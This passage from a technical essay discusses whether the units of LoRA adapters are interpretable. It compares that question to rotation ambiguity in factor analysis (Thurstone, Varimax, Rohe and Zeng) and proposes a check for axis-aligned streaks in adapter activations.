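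So in this simple case, the noise leads to directions that anyone could compute from an ordinary adapter in under a millisecond. With real inputs and a different loss, the favoured basis would change, much as the singular directions changed when one input varied more than the others.

The researchers checked the result on adapters for the language model DeBERTa-V3-base. They added the units one at a time, from the least noisy to the noisiest, and measured how much of the update's squared strength they had captured. The amounts captured in this order were much closer to the SVD's than those captured in random orders of the same units. But sorting almost any set of units by size would beat a random order, so an ordinary adapter with its units sorted by pᵢ would have been a better control.

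Starting from rank 16, the method kept about 14% of the units on RTE, a small language inference task, and 99% on the much larger MNLI. Its accuracy was 87.1% on RTE and 89.9% on MNLI, compared with 82.9% and 89.6% for ordinary LoRA. These results support using the noise to decide how many units an adapter needs, but they are not evidence about what each unit means.

### The same problem in factor analysis

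Psychologists faced the same ambiguity in factor analysis long before neural networks. Factor analysis explains scores on many tests by a few hidden factors, such as verbal and mathematical ability. A loading matrix L records how strongly each test depends on each factor. *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) states that L and LT fit the correlations between tests equally well for any invertible T, provided that the factors change to match. L has the same freedom as B, with T in place of R.

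In books published in 1935 and 1947, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that gives the loadings a "simple structure", in which most entries are close to zero. Ideally, each test depends on only a few factors and each factor affects a distinct group of tests. At first, analysts rotated the factors by hand. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, finds a rotation automatically by making the squared loadings as uneven as possible.

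Statisticians objected to interpreting the rotated factors. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) recounts that Anderson and Rubin proved in 1956 that every rotation fits equally well if the factors are Gaussian. Cosma Shalizi later asked, if rotating the factors has no consequences, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" On this view, the data don't support the rotated factors, and their neat appearance comes from the criterion used to select them.

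The running example shows how the criterion can supply the answer. All three rows of this table describe the same update.

| Criterion | What the units detect | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular on both sides (SVD) | The sum and difference of inputs 1 and 2 | The sum and difference of outputs 1 and 2 |
| As many zeros as possible in A | Input 1, and input 2 | (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) |
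| As many zeros as possible in B | (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) | Output 1, and output 2 |

Each criterion gives a description that is unique up to order, sign and scale, and someone who used only one criterion might never notice the other descriptions. Counting zeros also assumes that the individual inputs or outputs are meaningful, but the coordinates of a residual stream may not be.

Rohe and Zeng argue that the objection proves less than statisticians believed, because it depends on the Gaussian assumption. By Maxwell's theorem, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which independent factors look the same after every rotation. If two independent factors are each zero most of the time, plotting them against each other gives two streaks along the axes. Rotating the factors moves the streaks off the axes, so the correct rotation can be identified from the data. They prove that Varimax recovers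 such factors, up to order and sign, if their distributions have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, meets this condition.

Thurstone already used the streaks as a check and was cautious when a plot looked like a round cloud. Rohe and Zeng found clear streaks in a table of the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles, and Varimax lined them up with the axes.

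The same check is possible for an ordinary LoRA adapter, using its activations instead of its weights:

1. Record the bottleneck activations Ax for many tokens and subtract their average.
2. Transform them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which removes every effect of R except a rotation.
3. Apply Varimax, and plot the resulting activations against each other.

Streaks along the axes would be evidence from the texts for that basis, and a round cloud would mean that no rotation is better than another. The result depends on the choice of texts. Separating the factors also requires them to be independent, so two behaviours that usually occur in the same passages could still be mixed.

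A TopKLoRA adapter's design forces its activations to be sparse, so their sparsity is not evidence of this kind. With k = 8 and r = 64, the average unit is inactive on at least seven-eighths of tokens, regardless of the training data.
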